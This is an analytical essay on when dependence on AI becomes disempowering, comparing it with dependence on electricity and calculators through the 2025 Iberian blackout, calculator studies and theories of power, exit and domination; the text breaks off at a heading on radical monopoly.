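# Ordinary technological dependence and disempowering dependence on AI

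## What does it mean to depend on a technology?

A person, organisation or society depends on a technology if its sudden failure would cause them serious loss. Such dependence is old and mostly unremarkable. People depend on water pumps, telephone networks and spectacles, and still run their own lives well. Since chatbots and other AI systems entered everyday work in the early 2020s, researchers have disagreed about whether dependence on AI differs from dependence on earlier technologies.

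Two examples illustrate the disagreement. In one office, a power cut stops work for an afternoon. The staff notice immediately, know whom to call, and can do their jobs as well as before once the power returns. In another office, an AI system drafts decisions on housing applications and the staff sign them. Work continues, but the people who used to work out these decisions from the files have left or fallen out of practice, and nobody in the office can tell any longer whether a draft is right. It is harder to say what this office has lost than to count a lost afternoon, because the drafts may well be good.

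### Reliance, dependence and overreliance

Reliance means using a system for a task and acting on its output, whether or not one could do without it. Someone who follows a phone's directions to the station relies on the phone. Dependence is reliance whose sudden end would cause a serious loss, because no adequate substitute is quickly available. Someone can use a tool forty times a day without depending on it if there is a spare in the next drawer.

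Overreliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior rather than a feeling. Excessive trust often leads to overreliance, but people also rely on systems to save time. A hurried clerk who half distrusts a system but copies its answer anyway can therefore be overrelying on it.

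Dependence on a technology and overreliance on it can each occur without the other. A short-sighted driver depends heavily on her glasses and trusts them as much as she should. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an incident in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers overrelied badly on the model, but they could have stopped using it the same day, because the older ways of finding cases were still available. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word "overdependence" for a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning, and they say that either overdependence or overreliance can arise without the other. They also think each can make the other worse, since a person who stops practising gets worse at judging when to trust the machine.

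According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper about AI companions, research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is that the user accepted output that was wrong or harmful. By that definition, whether someone overrelies depends a good deal on luck. An office that signs every draft unread would not be overrelying in a week when all the drafts happened to be correct. Defining overreliance as relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants removes the luck. Oddly, though, it also means that if the second office's AI is very accurate, the staff who sign are not overrelying at all. Their problem is that they would keep signing if the accuracy fell next month.

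The literature does not use "reliance", "overreliance" and "dependence" consistently. For companionship, where there is no wrong answer to accept, *From Reliance to Overreliance* sets the threshold for overreliance at use that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, which sounds much more like dependence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method (repeated rounds of structured questions), has a risk category called "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence". This category treats dependence only as a result of misplaced reliance, so it leaves out cases like the driver who depends on good glasses.

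The confusion affects what a study can find. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners about their use of large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Most described what the paper calls functional dependence, meaning that the models had become part of their working day because they save time. There were also signs of overreliance, chiefly in people who turned to a model before the documentation or a colleague but still verified its output. If they verify competently, that reliance is sensible. Because the paper defines dependence as the integration of a useful tool into routine practice, the survey could not show which programmers might need a slow week to readjust if they lost the tool and which might be stuck. The researchers designed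 it to explore the range of experience, not to measure how common each pattern is.

### Who depends, for what, on which system, supplied by whom

Dependence relates four things: a user, a purpose, a technology and a supplier. "We depend on AI" leaves nearly all of them unspecified. A fuller statement would be that a clinic depends on a particular image classifier, leased from a particular firm, for the first reading of its scans. The same clinic might also use the classifier to train students without depending on it for that purpose, since it could stop doing so tomorrow.

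The supplier belongs in the description as well as the system. Suppose one office runs an openly released language model on its own machines, and another rents the identical model over the internet. The function is the same and so is the system, but only the second office can arrive on Monday to find that someone else has altered the model or raised the price. (Whether that gives the supplier power over the office, in the sense that political philosophers mean by domination, depends on more than this.)

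The first part of the relation, who depends, is the hardest to specify. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. They insist that anyone making a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. One of their recurring examples is a truck driver who neither designed nor made the truck's brakes. He can check them and report them to maintenance when they fail, but he relies on the haulage company or a nearby garage for the skill to repair them.

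In a modern society, most skills are held by a small share of people. Very few people can set a broken leg, and nobody counts that as a loss of control, because hospitals go on training enough people who can. The number of individuals who can no longer do something is therefore a poor measure of how dependent the society is. A society can also be more dependent than its members' separate backup plans suggest. Ten hospitals may each plan to borrow staff from a neighbour if their scheduling system breaks down, but if all ten use the same system, it may fail everywhere at once and leave none of them able to lend staff.

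### Monitoring, contesting, replacing

Three capacities decide how much a dependent party can still do about its situation.

To *monitor* a system is to notice when it is wrong, has changed or serves someone else's ends. Chin and colleagues report that Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly in early 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had got worse at her team's work after a February update. She cited 80 times as many requests to the model and 64 times as many output tokens (fragments of text) for what she judged to be worse results. A team with records like these can notice a change even if it doesn't know the cause. A formal approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written and that many Koreans took as mockery of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Seven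 people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval, some of them signing without opening the attachments.

To *contest* an output or decision is to challenge it and have it corrected. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for benefits, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. These families could monitor, in the relevant sense, because they knew they had not cheated. To contest the accusation, they needed an official with the authority and the will to overrule the flag. People cannot contest a decision through a complaints form that no such official reads.

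To *replace* is to obtain the function from another provider, another technology or human work. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, 2.3 million of them in the first month, in under two minutes each, compared with eleven for its human staff. It cut its workforce. Chin and colleagues report that service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and that the chief executive conceded the company had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna had given up much of its own skill, but it could rehire because the labour market still had many people who knew how to deal with an angry customer. If every large employer had made the same cut ten years earlier, rehiring would have been much slower.

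Ordinary dependence on a system leaves people able to monitor, contest and eventually replace it, themselves or through institutions that answer to them. Disempowering dependence erodes those abilities. Institutions matter because people often rely on them to do this work. Almost nobody tests their own drinking water, for example; a public laboratory does it for them. Dependence can erode these abilities partially, and some more than others. Contesting and replacing a system depend partly on monitoring it, since people seldom contest an error they cannot see or replace a system that seems to be working.

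### Where recent authors draw the line

Other writers have put the boundary elsewhere. The sociologist Carrigan, in *Why is it a bad thing to be dependent on LLMs?*, starts from a puzzle about himself. He depends on Google Maps to navigate, on glasses to see and on his phone to remember numbers, and made his peace with all three long ago, yet his dependence on language models still troubles him. He offers five reasons why it might be bad:

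- It keeps users from developing a capability they would otherwise have developed.
- It removes the practice that keeps an existing skill alive.
- It ties users to a paid subscription from a large technology firm.
- It exposes them to price rises and to a product that gets worse under commercial pressure.
- It removes the need to seek out other people to think with.

He adds that a person can benefit from a model today while creating problems for later, so the harms are "anticipated as much as they are actual".

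The list is useful because it separates worries about skill, suppliers and companionship, which people usually lump together. It does not solve his puzzle, though. The first two reasons apply just as well to map-reading and remembering telephone numbers, so he must be distinguishing the cases on some unstated ground, perhaps a conviction that writing and reasoning matter more than finding the right street. The list also leaves out error. Every item on it would stand if language models never made a mistake, and none of them explains what is wrong with the second office. The list also doesn't cover people who never chose the system, such as the applicants whose cases that office decides.

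Chin and colleagues sort kinds of dependence by their effect on control, which they define as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but would not happen on their own, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery win, because no honest method reliably produces one. By this definition, people can lose a skill and still gain control. Few people today can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which make them better at lighting fires than their ancestors were. Delegation counts as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the lost skill is important only in limited contexts. Glasses and stored phone numbers easily meet both conditions. Chin and colleagues think some uses of AI meet neither, and cite experiments in which people did worse on fractions and reading once their assistant was gone.

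That formula depends mainly on the technology being reliable, but it does not require that anyone be able to check whether it is. The second office could meet both conditions for years, with accurate drafts and no occasion to use the old skill, and still be unable to tell when the drafts became unreliable. Chin and colleagues' wider theory handles this case better than the short rule does. It makes control depend on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and on being able to set new goals when the old ones fail. An office that cannot evaluate its own decisions has lost the sensing part. The rule also needs to specify for whom the dependence is harmless, since a housing office may reach all its goals while a wrongly refused applicant has no recourse.

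*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also judges by results, though of a more inward kind. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill was integral to seeing accurately, judging authentically or acting on their values. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off. The definition explicitly concerns outcomes, not capacities. In one of the paper's examples, a person short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about clearing a forest. If the draft misstates her position, she has been disempowered in that instance, although she could have written the comment herself.

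On this definition, someone whose beliefs are accurate and whose actions suit her values is not disempowered, even if she owes both entirely to a system she could neither check nor leave. This gap affects how to read the paper's main result. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, in fewer than one in a thousand. This is evidence about what happens in conversations, but privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, which can rarely show whether a user could still manage without the assistant.

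Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose a test of capacity in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic risk. The test is whether people can reverse delegation in practice, rather than whether they keep a nominal right to withdraw it. An organisation may have full legal authority over a system and physical access to the switch, but be unable to use either because it has no workable way of carrying on without the system. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make stopping easier. Sienicki and Sienicki define meaningful agency as the practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. This is close to the three capacities above, and it does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component.

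A test based only on reversibility misses some bad cases. If the second office had a well-drilled team ready to take over the files, its delegation would be reversible, but nobody would call the team unless someone noticed the drafts going wrong. (Sienicki and Sienicki discuss detection as a separate problem.) Applied strictly, the test also flags cases that worry hardly anyone. No large hospital could in practice go back to working without electricity, and a generator would keep it running only for a short time. But a hospital can change its supplier, demand an explanation for a failure and press for different rules without giving up electricity.

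## Why is dependence on electricity and calculators usually tolerable?

Households, like hospitals, cannot easily go back to living without electricity. Without it, a home soon loses its lights, fridge, internet connection and often its heating, and few households could generate enough power to replace what they buy. A single company normally owns the wires to any one house. In most of Europe customers can switch retailers, but every retailer delivers over the same local network. Giving up mains power altogether means buying a lot of solar panels and batteries or living very differently.

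Hardly anyone regards dependence on electricity as disempowering, even though it is one of the most extreme cases of people losing the skills to do without a technology, finding it hard to give up, and relying on a few providers. This suggests that these three features are not enough to make dependence disempowering.

### What makes the grid tolerable

Dependence on electricity is usually tolerable partly because problems with the supply are easy to detect. People notice a power cut immediately, without any training. European mains power arrives at about 230 volts and 50 hertz whoever sells it and whatever the buyer does with it, so an electrician can test it with a cheap meter, and a kettle works equally well with any company's power. Electricity also doesn't convey judgements. A power company can overcharge a customer or cut her off, but she will notice both. The drafts in the housing office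 described earlier are judgements about people, and a bad draft can look exactly like a good one.

Rules and habits also help make dependence on electricity tolerable. Network companies usually have a duty to serve anyone in their area who pays, and a public regulator sets or approves what they charge for the use of the wires, so the owner can't charge whatever it likes to customers who can't leave. Hospitals and telephone networks keep backup batteries and generators. After a large failure, public bodies investigate and publish what they find.

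### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 one afternoon in 2025. Hedgecoe, in *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report*, described widespread chaos, with internet connections down and crowds waiting for news at Barcelona's Sants station. The blackout was the most severe on the European power system in more than 20 years, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation's briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids.

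The grid failed because its voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a European blackout. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the portion of electrical power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If they absorb too little, the voltage climbs until generators disconnect to avoid damage. Those generators then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbs further and more of them disconnect.

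Several things had left Spain exposed to this loop. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for falling short. Around midday, operators had damped a series of oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Portugal limited its 400-kilovolt lines to 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435, which left little room before generators began to disconnect.

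At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. An automatic defence cut off blocks of customers to reduce demand, which helps when there is too little generation but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

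Power came back faster than many people might have expected. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, reported that the first substation, at Hernani near the French border, was live again at 12:43 with power from France. By about five in the afternoon, electricity had returned to parts of ten Spanish regions. By four the next morning every transmission substation was live, and by seven the grid was meeting 99.95% of demand. Portugal's grid had come back shortly after midnight.

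The recovery was less certain than these times suggest. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so after a total collapse operators begin with a few that can start alone and reconnect the rest a piece at a time, a procedure called black start. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, judged the recovery "swift and effective", as González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. But it also found that nobody had ever tested the process comprehensively. Some stations in the contingency plans were unavailable when needed, so operators had to use others. The trade publication Digital Substation describes mandatory black-start tests, every three years or after significant changes to certain control and protection equipment, as critical to preparing for the next failure.

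So an electrical failure is obvious once the power goes out, but the weaknesses that lead to it may not be. The CNMC found signs that some breaches of the rules had persisted "for extended periods", but on 27 April no customer could have known about them, because they still had power. Even the investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse because, according to Digital Substation, the grid had too few of the instruments that record fast changes. Customers can tell whether they have power, but they rely on specialists to monitor the condition of the grid, and in this case the specialists missed or tolerated many problems.

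### Who had to answer for it

European law required an investigation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the inquiry's public record, shows that a panel of 49 people from grid companies and regulators across Europe began work on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the event. The panel published a factual report in October and a 472-page final report with 21 recommendations the following March. Its members included staff of Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart, both of which had an obvious stake in the findings, but its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected.

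The panel found no single root cause and did not assign liability, which was up to national authorities. On 17 April 2026 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened 20 sanctioning proceedings, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Regulador espanhol culpa Red Eléctrica pelo apagão de 2025*. The most serious was against Red Eléctrica, which faced a fine of up to €60 million. A week later the CNMC opened 35 more, mostly against the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*. The generators argued that Red Eléctrica had known about voltage problems from earlier warnings, and Red Eléctrica replied that the generators had not absorbed as much reactive power as required.

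The CNMC stressed that the alleged breaches did not in themselves make any company the cause of the blackout, as González (2026) noted in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. In October 2026 it expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The first penalties it quantified, in December 2026, were for minor infringements, for which fines are capped at €600,000, as reported in Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

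People who had lost money fared worse. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve announced claims of €175 million and €50 million, but had trouble working out whom to sue. A Portuguese industry association put its country's business losses at about €2 billion. Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica was running the grid more cautiously by keeping more conventional plants in operation. It calculated that this had cost €666 million by April 2026, or roughly four cents a day for a household on the regulated tariff.

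The public had only a limited ability to challenge its electricity suppliers after the blackout. A shopkeeper in Seville could do very little on her own, and she waited nearly a year for a full explanation. An official explanation did eventually come, from a panel that the operator sat on but did not lead, along with proposed rule changes and legal cases against the firms involved. Accountability was far from perfect, but the episode is fairly reassuring evidence that a dependent public has some means of correcting its supplier. It would be more reassuring if the regulator had found the untested restart plan before the blackout.

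### How the protections came about

A power company's duties to serve the poor and open its books come from law rather than from the technology itself. In the United States, legislators imposed these duties over several decades, often after something had gone wrong. Starting with Wisconsin and New York in 1907, states set up commissions to oversee electricity companies. Usually, a company got a territory to itself and in return accepted approved rates and a duty to serve. Some company heads had asked for state regulation, partly because they preferred it to having cities take over the business.

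By the 1920s large holding companies had found a way around the bargain. A holding company owned local utilities in many states, sometimes through several layers of other companies, and could charge them heavily for management and engineering. The utilities passed those charges on to customers. A state commission could examine the local company but had little power over a parent in another state. Samuel Insull's holding-company network collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. In 1935 Congress allowed federal authorities to break up the holding companies and to regulate wholesale power sold across state lines.

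Farmers complained instead that they could not get electricity at all. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains power, although most city homes did. Companies saw little profit in running miles of line to a handful of customers, and a duty to serve did little for farms outside any company's service area. The Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency founded in 1935, offered cheap loans, and farmers formed cooperatives to borrow the money and build the lines. Within about twenty years the great majority of farms had power.

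A farmer in one of these cooperatives still bought electricity from a local monopoly, but she was also one of its owners and could vote for its board. This greatly changed her position, even though her skill, her options for exit and the number of suppliers stayed the same. The history is not a clean experiment, because the Depression, federal money and cheaper equipment all played a part, and economists have long disputed how much state regulation lowered prices. But it does show that people once got electricity through very similar wires on much worse terms.

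### The Amish and the grid

Some people have chosen not to depend on the electric grid. The Amish, Christian communities mostly in North America, try to live somewhat apart from the surrounding society. Most will not connect their homes to the public grid, though many use electricity. They run lights and tools from batteries charged by diesel generators or solar panels, and drive larger machinery with compressed air. The large Amish settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against connection around 1920, when many of its neighbours were still waiting for a power line.

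They object mainly to the grid connection, which ties the home to the outside world and makes it easy to add one appliance after another, eventually including a television, without anyone deciding to live that way. A battery needs charging and a generator needs fuel, so each new use remains a visible choice that the church community can discuss. When dairies began to require refrigerated milk tanks, Lancaster farmers cooled the milk with diesel engines and stayed off the grid.

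The Amish still depend on outsiders to drill for oil and make batteries. But they can buy these things from many sellers and store them, and their workshops keep running when the public grid fails. This arrangement is less convenient and more expensive, and it works partly because the whole community accepts the same limits.

Regulation cannot resolve the Amish worry, because it concerns what people come to want once power is always available. A utility with perfect service and fair prices would worry the Amish just as much, or perhaps more. Ordinary grid customers can still monitor and contest their supply, so the Amish example does not show that they are disempowered. It does suggest that they have made a choice about how to live, mostly without noticing.

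### Calculators

Calculators need hardly any of this apparatus. A basic one is cheap and needs no account or subscription. The maker can't alter it remotely, and it keeps working after the maker goes out of business. Many firms make calculators, and any two should give the same answer to 17 times 23, which the user can also check with pencil and paper. A calculator only works out the sum it is given, so the user still decides which sum to do. Some writers think AI differs in this respect.

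The user still has to choose the right calculation. A nurse who multiplies when she should divide will get the wrong dose even if the calculator works perfectly. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, covers three studies of nursing students who worked out drug doses with or without a calculator. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetical errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators gave a slight and statistically marginal improvement overall but didn't help with the concepts. The third found no significant difference.

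People also often don't check a calculator's answer, even when checking is easy. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 120 students an on-screen calculator rigged to add 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it displayed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it for that problem, only 20 entered the calculation again or overrode the answer. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did so. At the end, only 4 of the 120 students said they had suspected anything.

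LaCour and colleagues then tried much larger errors, of 120%, and in a further study offered a reward for good performance. The reward made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious. In all three studies, students with better number skills were more likely to notice something wrong, but they were no less likely to use the calculator.

These results weaken the idea that people are safe with calculators because they check the answers, since mostly they don't. They are safe because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, and because a faulty model's answers would soon differ from those of other calculators. The errors that do happen are usually typing mistakes, and the user's main protection against those is a rough sense of the right answer. The experiment doesn't show how many of the students were unable to spot the error and how many weren't looking, but some mental arithmetic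 is still useful in either case.

### Did calculators damage arithmetic in schools?

When calculators entered classrooms in the 1970s, the great worry was whether children would keep that arithmetic. Hembree's doctoral dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), brought the early research together. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, turned it into a widely cited article in 1986. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale so that a reviewer can average them. Here, each effect size measured how far pupils who had used calculators scored above or below pupils who had learned the same material without them.

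Hembree drew 529 effect sizes from 79 reports, most of them dissertations and most about children between third and ninth grade. The most important comparisons came from tests taken without calculators, which show what the children could do alone. On these tests, pupils of average ability who had used calculators alongside traditional teaching did better in both routine exercises and problem solving. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost.

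Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, updated the work with 307 effect sizes from 53 later studies, and published a version as an article in 2003. When pupils could use calculators in the test, their operational and problem-solving skills improved at every grade and ability level, which is not very surprising. Without calculators in the test, the results depended on the group:

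| Pupils | Skills after using calculators in class, tested without them |
|---|---|
| Low ability, all grades | Paper-and-pencil skills improved |
| Average ability, high school | Paper-and-pencil skills improved |
| Average ability, kindergarten to grade 8 | Operational skills neither improved nor declined |
| High ability, all grades | Operational skills neither improved nor declined |

Ellington's summary of results does not repeat the finding of harm in fourth grade. A later British review, the *EEF Maths Evidence Review*, reached a similar view and rated the evidence as strong. It concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, and that they improve calculation skills when teachers integrate them into both teaching and testing. It still advised against daily use in primary school. It also found that pupils who learn to use a calculator alongside mental methods tend to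 use it less often and more effectively.

This is good evidence about schools that kept teaching arithmetic while also giving pupils calculators. It doesn't show what would happen if schools handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic, or how well the skills last. Ellington found too little data on retention for a statistically significant result, and too little on transfer to new problems for any analysis. None of these studies cover adults who haven't done long division since school. They have probably forgotten some of it, which probably does them no harm as long as they can still tell when an answer is ten times too big.

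### Heavy dependence, lost skill and monopoly

Losing a skill is not enough to make dependence disempowering. Many adults can no longer extract a square root by hand, but they lose no control because they can check one calculator against another and replace it cheaply. Electricity users depend heavily on something they have almost no skill in producing, and they buy it over a monopoly's wires. They can still notice an outage, get an official explanation and press for different rules. Heavy dependence, lack of skill and monopoly supply are therefore not enough to make dependence disempowering, either separately or together.

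Dependence on an electricity monopoly can still be harmful. Users can do without the skill of running a grid because engineers have it. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, tens of millions of people relied on a fairly small number of specialists to restart the power system from a complete shutdown, using a procedure that nobody had fully rehearsed. If those specialists had also lost the skill, dependence on the monopoly would have seemed much less tolerable by nightfall. The monopoly is also tolerable because outside regulators can inspect and fine it.

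Using electricity does little to weaken people's ability to monitor and contest their dependence on it. After another fifty years on the grid, they will still notice a power cut. Calculators are a slightly less comfortable case, since someone who never does sums in her head may gradually lose her sense of when an answer looks wrong. Someone might object that people have merely got used to a bad arrangement, and that calling it tolerable only describes the habit. That objection, which the Amish press, has some force on the question of how to live, but less on whether people can still monitor and contest their dependence.

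## When does dependence give someone else power over the dependent?

An electricity company could do a household a lot of harm by cutting it off, and it has that power only because the household needs electricity. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this kind of observation. He thought power belongs to a relationship between people and is not a trait like height. The same woman may boss one neighbour about and defer to another, so calling her powerful means little without saying over whom.

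### How dependence becomes power

In Emerson's theory, A depends on B if B can help or hinder A in getting something A wants. The dependence increases with how much A wants it and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. An alternative reduces dependence less if it has drawbacks. An employee with another job offer depends less on her present employer, but only a little less if the new office is two hours away. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to empirical research.

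B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. B may never ask for anything that A would resist, in which case nobody will see the power, but B still has it. Emerson's central claim is that this power equals A's dependence on B. Since B usually wants something from A as well, every relationship needs two equations:

- B's power over A = A's dependence on B
- A's power over B = B's dependence on A

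Emerson illustrated this with two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and tend to take turns. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with just one of them. The child with the new friend can now be choosier, and the other starts saying yes more often. Emerson expected this to happen even if none of the children understood why. The child who loses out wants to play as much as before and has as many playmates, but his position is worse only because his friend now has someone else to play with.

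When two sides depend on each other equally, each restrains the other, because either would leave if a demand were worse than losing the relationship. But both still have power over each other. Emerson pointed out that two people who need each other badly can control much of each other's lives, and might even both be controlled by the relationship. He therefore defined one side's power advantage as the difference between the two dependences, and the cohesion of the relationship as their average. Casual friends and inseparable friends may both have a power advantage of zero, but inseparable friends can ask far more of each other.

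Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side reacts. If A is the weaker side, four changes can restore the balance:

- A comes to want less of what B supplies.
- A finds other sources of it.
- B comes to want more from A, often because A offers B status.
- A joins forces with others who deal with B, so that B can no longer turn to them instead.

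The weaker side can also change its own values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and suggested that it might explain why some members of low castes submit without apparent pain. It doesn't change the imbalance, so the weaker side is just as exposed to the next demand. We therefore can't infer that a dependence is harmless because users don't mind it, since they may have adjusted to something they couldn't change.

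### The cost of leaving as a ceiling

A hypothetical clinic pays a company $60,000 a year for an AI system that does the first reading of its scans. A rival sells an equally good system for $70,000 a year. Switching would also cost a one-time $90,000 to connect the new system to the patient records, retrain staff and run both systems side by side for a few weeks. The clinic plans three years ahead.

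Over three years, the rival's system would cost 3 × $70,000 + $90,000 = $300,000, or $100,000 a year. The clinic will stay with its present provider as long as staying costs less than that, so the provider can raise its price by up to $40,000 a year, two-thirds of what the clinic now pays. It could also use this advantage to offer worse terms. If it closed its support line and this cost the clinic $25,000 a year in staff time, it could raise its price by only $15,000.

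The ceiling rises and falls with the cost of moving:

| The invented clinic's situation | One-off cost of moving | Highest yearly price it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| It keeps its records in a format that any system can read | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| It spends five years connecting other systems to this one | $180,000 | $130,000 |

The clinic might bring about the increase to $130,000 without anyone planning it, through a series of sensible decisions that each save some work. If the rival also closed and nobody on the staff could still do first readings, the ceiling would rise to whatever the scanning service is worth to the clinic.

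The provider depends on the clinic too. Suppose it spends $35,000 a year serving the clinic and makes a profit of $25,000. If the clinic left at today's price, it would lose $40,000 a year and the provider would lose $25,000, so the provider has the advantage. If the provider charged the full $100,000, the clinic would lose nothing by leaving and the provider would lose $65,000, so a sensible provider would charge less. The clinic could also bargain jointly with 39 others like it, which would put $1 million a year of the provider's profit at risk.

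The cost of leaving limits only those changes that the clinic notices. If the provider quietly substituted a cheaper system that missed more tumours, the clinic would see the same bill and have no reason to look elsewhere. Patients, who never chose the provider, would bear most of the harm.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for change, which he called voice. Often one can substitute for the other. A woman with ten cafés on her street can switch cafés instead of complaining about the coffee. A household with one power line can't easily leave, so it has to rely on complaining. But complaints are more persuasive when the person making them could leave. Where leaving is impossible, complaints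 need other backing, such as a vote or a regulator.

Exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them over long distances, and Hirschman concluded that the competition had made things worse. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the lost revenue put little pressure on the railways because they could count on public money.

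The same thing could happen to the clinic's provider. The clinics that test their systems most carefully may be the first to leave a bad one, and the provider would then hear only from clinics that don't test. Customers in a market can switch often and still put little pressure on a provider to fix errors.

### Domination

Emerson's theory explains how much power one side has, but not whether there is anything wrong with it. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett have worked on that question as political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), which takes freedom to mean having no master. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere in certain of another person's choices at will and with impunity.

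Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) adds the difficulty of leaving. In his account, domination requires a social relationship, so bad weather can't dominate anyone. One side must have more power than the other, and the weaker side must be unable to leave without losing too much. The stronger side's power must also be arbitrary, meaning that no effective rules or procedures control its use. All this comes in degrees. Andreas Schmidt disagrees that the power must be unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes his example of two equally skilled gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at any moment. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other, which fits Emerson's point that balance doesn't remove power.

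A regulated electricity company might not dominate its customers, even though they can't leave it and it has far more power than they do. It has a duty to serve them and its charges are limited, so it can't treat them as it likes. If it disconnects a customer without good grounds, she can appeal to an official who can overrule it.

Emerson gave a similar example from a university. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean told him to polish the dean's car. Emerson used the word "authority" for power that a group supports and limits in this way. Such authority depends on the group actually stepping in. A regulator would offer customers very little protection if it never refused a company anything, and it could itself dominate people if it answered to nobody.

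Suppose the clinic's provider has kept its price the same for ten years, and its founder wants the clinic to do well. But the contract lets the provider change the price or the system whenever it likes, no regulator oversees it, and the clinic can't afford to leave. Pettit would say the provider still dominates the clinic. The standard comparison is with a slave whose master never interferes with him but could at any time. Pettit holds that only external checks reduce domination, so the provider can't reduce it by promising to behave well.

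Even if the provider is kind, the clinic has practical reasons to worry. The founder might sell the company next month. The clinic's director might also decide not to publish the system's error rates for fear of annoying the provider. The provider's power would then have changed what the clinic does without the provider asking for anything.

Sharma and colleagues also reject good intentions as a defence, but for a different reason. They think an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is. Because they judge by outcomes, a provider that could interfere but never did would not disempower anyone in their sense, whereas for Pettit the ability to interfere is enough.

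Critics say that Pettit's definition makes domination far too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a very strong man who could overpower most of the people he meets and a carer who could injure the person she looks after. Calling this domination seems wrong. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggested counting only actual or attempted interference. But then a woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly placating him would not be dominated, which seems worse. A better reply is to ask what someone could do without facing a penalty. A carer who would go to prison for hurting her patient has much less power over him than one whom nobody would punish. This also explains why regulating the electricity company makes so much difference.

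### Radical monopoly

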